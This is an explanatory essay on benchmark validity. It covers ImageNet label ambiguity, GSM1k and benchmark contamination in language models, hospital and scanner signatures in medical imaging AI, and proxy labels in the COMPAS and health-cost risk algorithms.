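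Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, measured the effect on 10,000 ImageNet images. They used the top five predictions of ten systems as alternative labels and asked workers about each label separately, as in ImageNet's original procedure. For nearly 40% of the images, workers selected another label at least as often as the official one. Workers selected far fewer labels when they had to choose one for each object from a short list. The official label of an ambiguous image therefore depended mostly on which search had returned it.

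More than a fifth of the images contained objects from several classes. In nearly a third of these, most workers thought the official label did not describe the main object. Systems scored over 10 points lower on images with several objects, but the difference almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues accepted the label of any object in the image. So part of the apparent failure to recognize objects came from allowing only one correct label per image.

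Some errors in the data raised the systems' scores. In pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, the most prominent object was often a military uniform. Systems still tended to answer "pickelhaube", probably because they had learned how ImageNet labels such pictures. A rebuilt test that used the same searches and the same question would also mark that answer correct, so agreement between the two tests would not show that the score is valid.

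### School mathematics written again

Contamination is a bigger risk for language models than it was for the systems tested on ImageNet, because language models learn from text collected from the internet. OpenAI released GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a new set in the same style, to find out how far models had memorised GSM8k.

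Human annotators wrote the problems without help from any language model. Each annotator saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed a given number of steps. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the original answer, and the team dropped problems where the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a further audit. The team removed another 170 to keep the answers about as large as those in GSM8k, leaving 1,205.

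The team also checked that the two sets matched. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two models that predate GSM8k's release, and so could not have been trained on it, scored about the same on both sets. Even so, Zhang and colleagues warn that the sets are "only highly similar, but not identically distributed".

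Some models lost up to 8% on the new problems, and most versions of Phi and Mistral did worse on them. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. This result is easier to interpret than ImageNet-v2's uniform drop because, if the new problems had simply been harder, the leading models should have lost ground too, unless they were so good at such problems that the added difficulty didn't affect their scores.

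Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text word for word also tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems, although this likelihood explained only about a third of the variation (r² = 0.36). Memorising the test did not mean that a model lacked the skill, since Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems. Mistral Large showed no drop, although Mistral's smaller models did. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept the test out of only its largest model's training data. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

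A rebuilt set is useful for this purpose only until models train on it. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first and promised to release it by June 2025. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes a new version of one category of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The new version is suitable only for models whose training data ends before 2024. It passed four tests of whether it was indistinguishable from the original. The paper compares twenty models' scores on both versions, and three that an earlier study had tested for memorisation all had substantially inflated scores on the original.

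### Newer comparisons

Recent comparisons have often used newly collected tasks that match the old ones less closely. SWE-bench asks AI systems to fix reported problems in real software. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tested the coding agent OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the SWE-bench Verified subset and on newly collected tasks, using the same settings. The agent solved 43.2% of the old tasks and 19.25% of the new ones. But many of the new tasks came from software projects that SWE-bench had not used, so the gap reflects the change in the kind of software as well as any benefit from familiar tasks. *SWE-rebench* (2025) made a similar comparison using an automated collection procedure. DeepSeek's models led the other open models on SWE-bench Verified and on two sets of new tasks.

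*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a November 2026 comparison that used altered versions of existing tasks instead of new ones. Researchers tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.1-Pro on 89 coding tasks and on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. The models scored 13.3 and 15.8 points lower on the altered tasks. Those tasks may have been harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. The researchers did find that some base models, which have had only the first stage of training, could reproduce complete benchmark questions and answers that were not in the prompt.

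But fresh items don't always lower scores. The AIME competition sets new problems every year, and *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 problems when they came out. A model cannot get such a score by remembering the answers to earlier years' problems, although the new problems resemble them.

### When rankings survive

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt draws a more favourable conclusion from the ImageNet studies in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts that accuracy figures rarely carry over from one dataset to another, but argues that model rankings do, and that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. If he is right, developers who adopted whichever design led on ImageNet chose well, even though the scores were too high.

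Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset meant to be unlike ImageNet. They used 1,000 classes different from ImageNet's and picked images by comparing web captions with dictionary definitions. No person checked the labels. They then trained six model architectures, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, from scratch on the new images. The best scored about 50%, against 85% on ImageNet, but the six ranked in the same order on both datasets, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar proportion.

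Noisy labels can lower systems' scores without changing their ranking. If a tenth of the labels in a 1,000-class test are random, a system that would have scored 80% gets about 72%, and one that would have scored 70% gets about 63%.

Recht and colleagues give a simple model for harder images. Each system has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The system's accuracy is

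Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose two systems have skills of 1 and 0.5, and σ is 0. At μ = 0 they score 84% and 69%. If μ rises to 0.5, they score 69% and 50%. The order stays the same, and the gap widens from 15 points to 19, much as it did on ImageNet-v2.

Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and it assumes that the same images are hard for every system. If systems have different weaknesses, changing the mix of images can reverse their ranking, as Li's formula shows. The systems in the ImageNet studies were mostly trained on the same images, which makes shared weaknesses more likely.

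The evidence that rankings survive is also better for large differences between systems than for small ones. The six designs in ImageNot span about a decade of progress. Among the closely matched leaders on ImageNet-v2, a system that had been fourth moved into first place, although it and the old leader both scored 72.2%. Someone choosing between the top few systems would therefore learn little from the stability of the overall order.

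Salaudeen and Hardt also gave each design the same budget for training and tuning. Language models, however, are trained on different data, and Hardt compares them to students who have prepared unequally for an exam. For example, two models with the same GSM8k score could differ by several points on the new problems in GSM1k. To correct for this, Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it, a method he developed with Guanhua Zhang and Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo.

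*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tests a version of this remedy that needs no separate training data. When researchers tested models directly, the rankings on GSM8k differed from those on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. After all the models had the same extra training, the two rankings agreed much more closely. This supports Hardt's view for models with that training, but most users get models without it.

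Benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking are also less stable. Hardt notes that adding weak models to some of them can change the order of the leaders, because a combined ranking works like an election with several candidates. Question format can also affect rankings. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its model rankings with those from HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four that required answers in an exact format. HELM's prompts included worked examples, while the paper's did not. The comparison covered only three models, so swapping two of them could change a correlation substantially.

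There is less evidence outside images and text. *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for systems that recognise activities such as walking from wearable sensors, notes that datasets in this field differ in their sensors, sampling rates and activities. Its makers knew of no study of how many datasets are needed for a stable ranking.

A stable ranking also cannot replace an accurate score for every purpose. A ranking could be enough to help the clinic that reads the invented hospital's result choose which of two systems to buy. But to decide whether a doctor must check every X-ray that the system clears, the clinic needs to know how many pneumonias the system will miss among the clinic's own patients.

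## Comparisons across hospitals, scanners and laboratories

Medical researchers tend to test one system on data that several hospitals collected in their own ways, and seldom rebuild a test set as others rebuilt ImageNet. They have found that medical images contain site signatures, traces such as stain colour or scanner sharpness that reveal which institution produced an image. The underlying differences in equipment and procedure are called batch effects.

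A site signature can inflate a score when some hospitals supply a higher proportion of diseased cases than others. Suppose hospital A supplies 90 malignant and 10 benign slides, and hospital B supplies 10 malignant and 90 benign. A system that answers "malignant" whenever it detects hospital A's pinker stain, and "benign" otherwise, gets 180 of the 200 slides right, or 90%. If each hospital had supplied 50 slides of each kind, the system would get 50%. If A had supplied the mostly benign set and B the mostly malignant one, it would get 10%.

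Dividing the 200 slides at random into a training set and a test set does not reveal the problem, because the link between hospital and diagnosis is the same in both. Measuring accuracy separately at each hospital does not reveal it either, because accuracy is 90% at both. Yet the system labels every slide from A malignant and every slide from B benign, so it cannot distinguish between patients at the same hospital. Medical researchers often report the AUC, which here is the chance that a system gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system gets 1. The stain-reading system has an AUC of 0.5 within either hospital but 0.9 on the pooled slides. In 81% of the possible pairs of one malignant and one benign slide, the malignant slide comes from A and the benign one from B, so the system orders them correctly. In another 18%, both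 slides come from the same hospital, so they tie, which counts as half.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues looked for this effect in 158,323 chest X-rays, of which 112,120 came from the American National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The team trained one neural network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both, then tested all three on X-rays left out of training.

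| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on NIH and Mount Sinai combined | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined X-rays, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each hospital's X-rays separately. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia, while NIH supplied 80% of those without it. Ranking the X-rays only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, gave an AUC of 0.861.

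The 0.931 overstated how well the network could distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it within a single hospital, so the fall to 0.815 in Indiana doesn't show that it lost skill at a new hospital. It did about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai, and better in Indiana than either network trained on a single hospital. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so these comparisons are rough (the 95% interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885). Neither single-hospital network did significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital, though each did worse at the other's hospital.

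To test their explanation, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two large hospitals. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
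| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Choosing different patients from the same two archives raised the AUC from 0.739 to as much as 0.899, while the scores in Indiana fell, although their intervals overlap. This is better evidence of a shortcut than a drop in score at a new hospital, because the machines and labelling methods were the same in all five sets.

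Another network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but it could also identify the hospital without them. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

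X-rays can differ recognisably between departments of the same hospital. A neural network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed how different the images looked only when they went through them by hand. A system could therefore have improved its pneumonia score on a test drawn entirely from Mount Sinai by recognising which machine took each X-ray.

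Part of the difference in pneumonia rates probably came from the labels, because Mount Sinai's labelling software counted a pneumonia whenever a radiologist's report mentioned one as a possibility. The mix of patients was the other cause, since most of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

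### When the outside test shares the shortcut

In 2020 many teams reported AI systems that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They often took the COVID-19 X-rays from one source and the others from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated this arrangement. Its first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites with the 112,120 X-rays from NIH. The second took both kinds from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays from the regional hospital system and 96,270 others from one hospital.

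Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on unseen X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish X-rays. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to be safer, but networks trained on it also did badly on the first dataset. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so the Spanish cases were probably not just harder to see.

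DeGrave and colleagues also edited the images and found that swapping the left-right markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and a negative one shifted the network's predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. These experiments show that the networks used the markers and the patient's position, whereas a network's ability to identify the hospital shows only that the images contain information it could use.

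Testing at another hospital does not always expose a shortcut. Suppose two hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, with the beam entering from the front, and other patients standing, with the beam entering from behind. A system that recognises the direction of the beam will seem to detect disease at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify the beam direction and the patient's sex in data from new hospitals, and that the difference in positioning between COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays appeared in both of their datasets. They concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. That is plausible, since half of the performance was lost at new hospitals and shortcuts probably explain some of the rest, but they did not measure how much.

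In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) used ADHD-200, a collection of brain scans from people with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A classifier using features from a brain-imaging model called SwiFT diagnosed 77% of people correctly when the patients and healthy people all came from one site in Beijing. Accuracy was 72% at a site called KKI and 61% for the two sites together. When the researchers took only healthy people from Beijing and only patients from KKI, accuracy rose to 100%. It was also 100% when they took only patients from Beijing and only healthy people from KKI, and when the classifier identified which site healthy people came from.

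Scans can differ even when the equipment is the same. The Beijing site collected three batches with identical scanners and settings, but the third formed a distinct cluster in the features of another model, BrainLM. A provenance record listing only the scanner and its settings would not have explained the difference.

### Keeping each hospital on one side of the split

Many AI systems for pathology, the study of diseased tissue, were trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas, an archive of more than 20,000 slide images from many hospitals, and often tested on it too. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied over 3,000 of the archive's patients with six kinds of cancer. A network identified the contributing hospital from the slides with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer.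 A network that used the patients' clinical details instead averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between the patients explain little of what distinguishes one hospital's slides from another's.

Developers usually test such systems by cross-validation. They divide the patients into, say, three groups, train on two, test on the third, and rotate. If they divide the patients at random, each hospital's slides end up in both the training and test data. Howard and colleagues put all of a hospital's slides into one group, so they never tested a network on slides from a hospital it had trained on.

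This can leave the groups badly unbalanced. Suppose hospitals C and D join A and B, each with 100 slides, and 70 of C's and 30 of D's are malignant. Putting A with C gives one group 160 malignant slides out of 200 and the other 40. Putting A with B gives each group 100. A network trained on A and B may still learn that A's stain means cancer, but this will not help it on C and D. With dozens of hospitals, finding the best grouping by hand is impractical, so Howard and colleagues used quadratic programming, an optimisation method. For 32 of the 58 features they tried to predict, the groups were as well balanced as with a random division. Seven features had substantial imbalances, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed.

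Training and testing on data from different hospitals, instead of dividing the data at random, lowered the AUC by an average of 0.069. Of 56 features that networks could predict under the random division, 20 could no longer be predicted.

| Feature predicted from the slide | AUC, random division | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
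| Cancer progression within three years, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mucinous type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Results varied widely around the average. Predictions of features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as a tumour's grade, changed little or not at all. The same was true of predictions of some mutations, including BRAF in colorectal cancer, which had already been validated on data from outside the archive. But in breast cancer, the apparent ability to predict patients' ancestry disappeared. Ancestry differs greatly between hospitals because they serve different areas.

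The lower scores may also be wrong. Some of the mutations were rare, so chance could have moved their AUCs considerably. The method would also miss a real link between tissue and outcome if it existed at only one hospital. Hospitals kept apart within one archive may still share features that a completely separate dataset would lack. But the method requires only a record of where each slide came from, and developers can use it to find problems before they pay for a study elsewhere.

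### Measuring the signature inside a model

Networks can learn features that identify a hospital without being trained to do so. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) used two existing networks to extract features from 8,579 slides in the same archive, then trained a small classifier to name the hospital from those features. Among the 24 largest contributors, the classifier was right 70% of the time with features from a network trained only on ordinary photographs, and 86% of the time with features from KimiaNet, which had been trained to classify cancers on the archive's slides. This suggests that KimiaNet learned to recognise hospitals because that helped it classify cancers, since 57 of the 141 institutions had supplied only one kind of cancer.

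Most new pathology systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on many unlabelled slides. It converts each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers called an embedding, and developers train simpler classifiers on the embeddings. Patches that the model represents as similar have embeddings close together, so researchers can check whether a patch's nearest neighbours show the same tissue or come from the same hospital.

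de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, turned this check into a number, the robustness index. They took the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch and calculated

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

A value above 1 means cancer type matters more than hospital. Of the ten models tested, only Virchow2 exceeded 1, at 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%. When a patch was misclassified using Phikon-v2's embeddings, the closest patches of the wrong cancer type came from the same hospital in over 95% of cases, compared with the 20% expected if hospitals had no influence.

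Kömen and colleagues later used a revised index in PathoROB, a public benchmark. It covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). The revised version ignores neighbours that match a patch in both respects or in neither, because they cannot show which mattered more. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give the formula as

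RI = SO / (SO + OS)

where SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from other hospitals, OS is the number with other biology from the same hospital, and both are totals over all patches.

Suppose a patch of tumour has ten neighbours. Five are tumour from the same hospital, one is tumour from another hospital, three are normal tissue from the same hospital, and one is normal tissue from another hospital. The original index is (5 + 1)/(5 + 3) = 0.75, and the revised index is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. A value of 1 on the original index, or 0.5 on the revised one, means that biology and hospital are evenly matched, so readers need to know which version a paper used. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues found values from 0.463 to 0.877 for 20 models on the revised index. Most models scored above 0.5, but none reached the maximum of 1.

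The revised index can rest on a small part of the data. If all of a patch's neighbours are tumour from its own hospital, the patch contributes nothing. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node slides, Grisi and colleagues found that only 10% to 46% of patches counted, depending on the model, so the index compared models on different patches. They propose a margin that every patch receives:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

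d_SO is the average distance from a patch to the five nearest patches with the same biology from other hospitals, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest with other biology from the same hospital. If d_SO is 0.2 and d_OS is 0.3, the margin is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. A negative margin means that the patches with other biology from the same hospital are closer, on average, than those with the same biology from other hospitals.

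On Camelyon, 13 of 20 models had a positive median margin. The best median was 0.20, as in the example, so even for the best models the wrong tissue was typically only one and a half times as far away. Virchow2 tied for the best median, but 13% of its patches had a margin of zero or less, as did 99% of Hibou-L's. Yet a simple classifier using Hibou-L's embeddings could tell tumour from normal tissue with about 97% accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

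The new margin adds little for choosing between models, since it ranked the 20 models almost exactly as the robustness index did (a rank correlation of 0.95). Unlike the index, it identifies the vulnerable patches. Grisi and colleagues also trained classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly linked. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 at hospitals in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones. All these measures need a correct record of each image's hospital, and they cannot detect a signature whose source nobody recorded.

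### The same tissue on six scanners

A system may do worse at a second hospital because the patients are less ill, the laboratory stains slides differently, the scanner is older or the doctors use another definition of the disease. A comparison between hospitals measures the combined effect of these differences. A clinic deciding whether to use the system needs to know that combined effect, but a developer can't tell from it what to fix.

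Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, isolated the effect of the scanner by scanning 323 lung-cancer specimens on six machines from five manufacturers, and again on one of those machines at a lower magnification. They trained classifiers on top of five foundation models to predict from the images whether a tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene, which laboratory tests had determined. The patient and the laboratory result were the same in every scan of a specimen, so any change in the prediction had to come from the scanning.

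The predictions did change across the six scanners. For each specimen, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a classifier's outputs by the absolute value of their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, averaged between 0.32 and 0.45 for the five models. It does not reliably show how many diagnoses would differ, because an output of zero means a 50% chance of a mutation and the ratio grows as the mean approaches zero. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the coefficient is 0.05 if the mean is 2 and 0.5 if the mean is 0.2. All the scans fall on the same side of zero in the first case, and most may still do so in the second.

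Carloni and colleagues reduced the variation by adding a training step that makes embeddings of the same specimen more similar across scanners and embeddings of different specimens from the same scanner less similar. The coefficient fell by between 8% and 69%, and the AUC for the mutation rose slightly for all five models. The method worked best with scanners of different makes, and the least successful combinations most often included two similar machines from one manufacturer.

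Rescanning cannot show how a system would perform on another hospital's patients, and rescanning slides that one laboratory has already stained cannot show the effect of differences in staining. Howard and colleagues simulated such a difference by artificially altering the stain in some slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh. A network identified the altered slides perfectly, and the stain influenced its success more than a real biological difference between tumours did. This supports the view that staining makes up much of the signature in the archive, although scanning and image compression may also contribute.

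### How far corrections help

Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of every slide towards a common standard. Howard and colleagues found that it only modestly reduced a network's ability to recognise hospitals, with the average AUC staying above 0.85 for every cancer and every method they tried. Normalisation changes an image's average colours more than its texture, which also differs between hospitals. Converting the slides to greyscale removed the most information about the hospital, but Howard and colleagues warn that it probably discards some biological information as well.

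*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harsher case with slides from two Dutch hospitals. In the most extreme training set, all the normal tissue came from one hospital and all the tumour tissue from the other. The test set reversed this pairing. Classifiers built on existing foundation models did well after balanced training, but after training on the extreme set their AUCs fell almost to zero, as happens when a system has learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Macenko normalisation, a widely used colour correction, recovered part of the loss.

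When the team trained on some hospitals and tested on others without reversing any link, the same correction made little difference and sometimes lowered the scores slightly. Training to remove information about the hospital from the features generally made results worse. The researchers' own method has a general-purpose AI model describe the tissue in words, leaving out stain colour and brightness, and then converts the description into numbers. It kept near-perfect scores on the Dutch slides. On lung-cancer slides it also lost accuracy as the link grew stronger, but it was the only method whose AUC stayed above 0.5 in the most extreme case.

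Batch correction adjusts the numerical features that a model extracts from an image, rather than the image itself. A common method, ComBat, estimates how each site shifts the average and spread of every feature, then removes those shifts. Tao and colleagues applied it to the embeddings of two brain-imaging models, using the nine sites of ADHD-200.

| Model | Classifier | Site named correctly, before and after | Diagnosis correct, before and after |
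|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM | linear | 94% → 29% | 67% → 66% |
| BrainLM | non-linear | 90% → 64% | 68% → 68% |
| SwiFT | linear | 89% → 25% | 71% → 61% |
| SwiFT | non-linear | 85% → 52% | 68% → 66% |

After the ComBat correction, a linear classifier could rarely identify the site, but a more flexible one still could in more than half of cases. A researcher who used only the linear classifier would have thought that the site signature was nearly gone. Tao and colleagues describe diagnostic accuracy as essentially unchanged. This is true for BrainLM, but accuracy fell by ten points for SwiFT with the linear classifier. Some of SwiFT's earlier accuracy may have come from recognising sites, or ComBat may have removed useful information about the disorder.

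In pathology, *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with batch correction and still found drops in performance between medical centres. Retraining the foundation models has had larger effects on the robustness index. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, extra training raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved their results on other benchmarks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains of 0.048 to 0.366, with models levelling off at around 0.9. On slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, however, slightly fewer of a patch's neighbours shared its class afterwards. A model with a higher index is less likely to rely on a hospital shortcut, but the index does not measure accuracy at a hospital that contributed no data.

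Corrections are least useful where the confounding is complete. If hospital A supplied only malignant slides and hospital B only benign ones, a program that removed every difference between the hospitals would also remove every difference between malignant and benign tissue. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to obtain benign slides from A or malignant ones from B. DeGrave and colleagues say that, for the same reason, methods that hide an image's source from the network cannot be used on the COVID-19 datasets.

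## Labels taken from arrests, bills and other official records

The reference labels in the scanner study came from laboratory tests, but many evaluations of risk prediction take theirs from an institution's routine records. Police record arrests, insurers record payments and hospitals record billing codes for their own purposes, and evaluations then treat these records as the truth about crime or illness. Such a label is a proxy, a recorded event used in place of something nobody recorded. Some coding benchmarks similarly take their tasks and answers from the records of software projects.

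The problem is worse when an institution records a larger share of events for some groups than for others, because the groups are then no longer comparable, as they would be if it missed the same share in each. Suppose 1,000 defendants from a northern district and 1,000 from a southern one are released, and 300 from each reoffend within two years. Police patrol the north more heavily, so they arrest 200 of the northern reoffenders but only 100 of the southern ones, and they arrest no innocent people. System A flags exactly the 600 people who reoffend. System B flags only the 300 whom the police will arrest.

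| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People who offend again | 300 | 300 |
| People whom police arrest again | 200 | 100 |
| A's flags that count as errors | 100 | 200 |
| B's flags that count as errors | 0 | 0 |
| Offenders B misses | 100 | 200 |

When evaluators use arrests as the labels, half of A's flags count as false alarms. A also looks unfair to southerners, because it flags 22% of southerners with no new arrest (200 of 900), compared with 12.5% of such northerners (100 of 800). B gets a perfect score, although it misses two thirds of the southern offenders and makes northerners look twice as dangerous as southerners.

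### Re-arrest in the COMPAS data

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores for people in Broward County, Florida. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the data covers defendants scored in 2013 and 2014, matched to public criminal records by name and date of birth. ProPublica argued that the tool was biased, because Black defendants with no new arrest were more likely than white ones to have received a high score. The tool's maker replied that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of re-arrest in both groups. Both sides measured reoffending by re-arrest.

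Computer scientists then adopted the data as a standard benchmark for methods of making algorithms fairer. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argued in *It's COMPASlicated* that it is a poor benchmark. Nobody observes all crime, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, so the gap between re-arrest and reoffending differs by race. Bao and colleagues cite research that found racial differences even in arrests for violent crime, which others had proposed as an unbiased measure.

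The information that risk tools use has the same bias. Bao and colleagues quote a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalls that police there arrested Black men for trivial things, so three past arrests meant little for a Black man but were a bad sign for a white man. If the same policing produces both the past arrests and the new ones, a tool can score well partly by predicting what the police will do.

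Judges' decisions also affect the data, because researchers can observe whether someone is re-arrested only while that person is out of jail. The two-year follow-up is a poor match for decisions about pretrial release, because it counts arrests made after a defendant's case has closed.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a separate processing error. ProPublica removed people with less than two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but kept those who had one. Suppose police re-arrest 400 of 1,000 people with full follow-up, and 60 of 200 with less. Removing only the 140 who had no new arrest gives a re-arrest rate of 43% (460 of 1,060), instead of the 40% found by removing all 200. Many researchers had used the files as they were, apparently without checking for such errors.

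Fixing that error would correct the re-arrest rate, but nobody has a better label for whether these defendants reoffended. In other studies, researchers have asked people about their own offences, which measures crime more accurately. Where they cannot do this, they can recalculate their results under different assumptions about how many offences the police missed. Bao and colleagues also cite a study showing that forcing a system to be fair according to biased labels can make it less accurate and less fair according to the true ones.

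*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts these objections but still uses COMPAS, so that readers can compare its method with an earlier one tested on the same data. It warns that the data has no reliable ground truth. Comparability is a reasonable defence of a technical comparison, but it does not support claims about which method would treat defendants better. Bao and colleagues recommend that researchers who only want to compare methods use well-designed simulations, in which they set the true answers themselves.

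### Medical costs as a measure of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, could compare the proxy with a better label. They studied one of the commercial algorithms that American health systems use to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra nursing and primary care. Their data covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

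The algorithm's stated purpose was to predict health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs. It did not use race as an input, and it appeared fair when measured against costs. At the median score, subsequent costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

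Both results can be true because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible barriers to care, including transport, work, childcare and distrust of the health system. Even perfectly predicted costs would therefore have understated Black patients' needs. The count of chronic conditions is also an official record, and it may miss illnesses in people who see doctors less often, so the real gap could be wider.

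The researchers trained three new models the same way, each on a different label, and examined the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs from the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

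Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so the model would score lower on a test based on cost.

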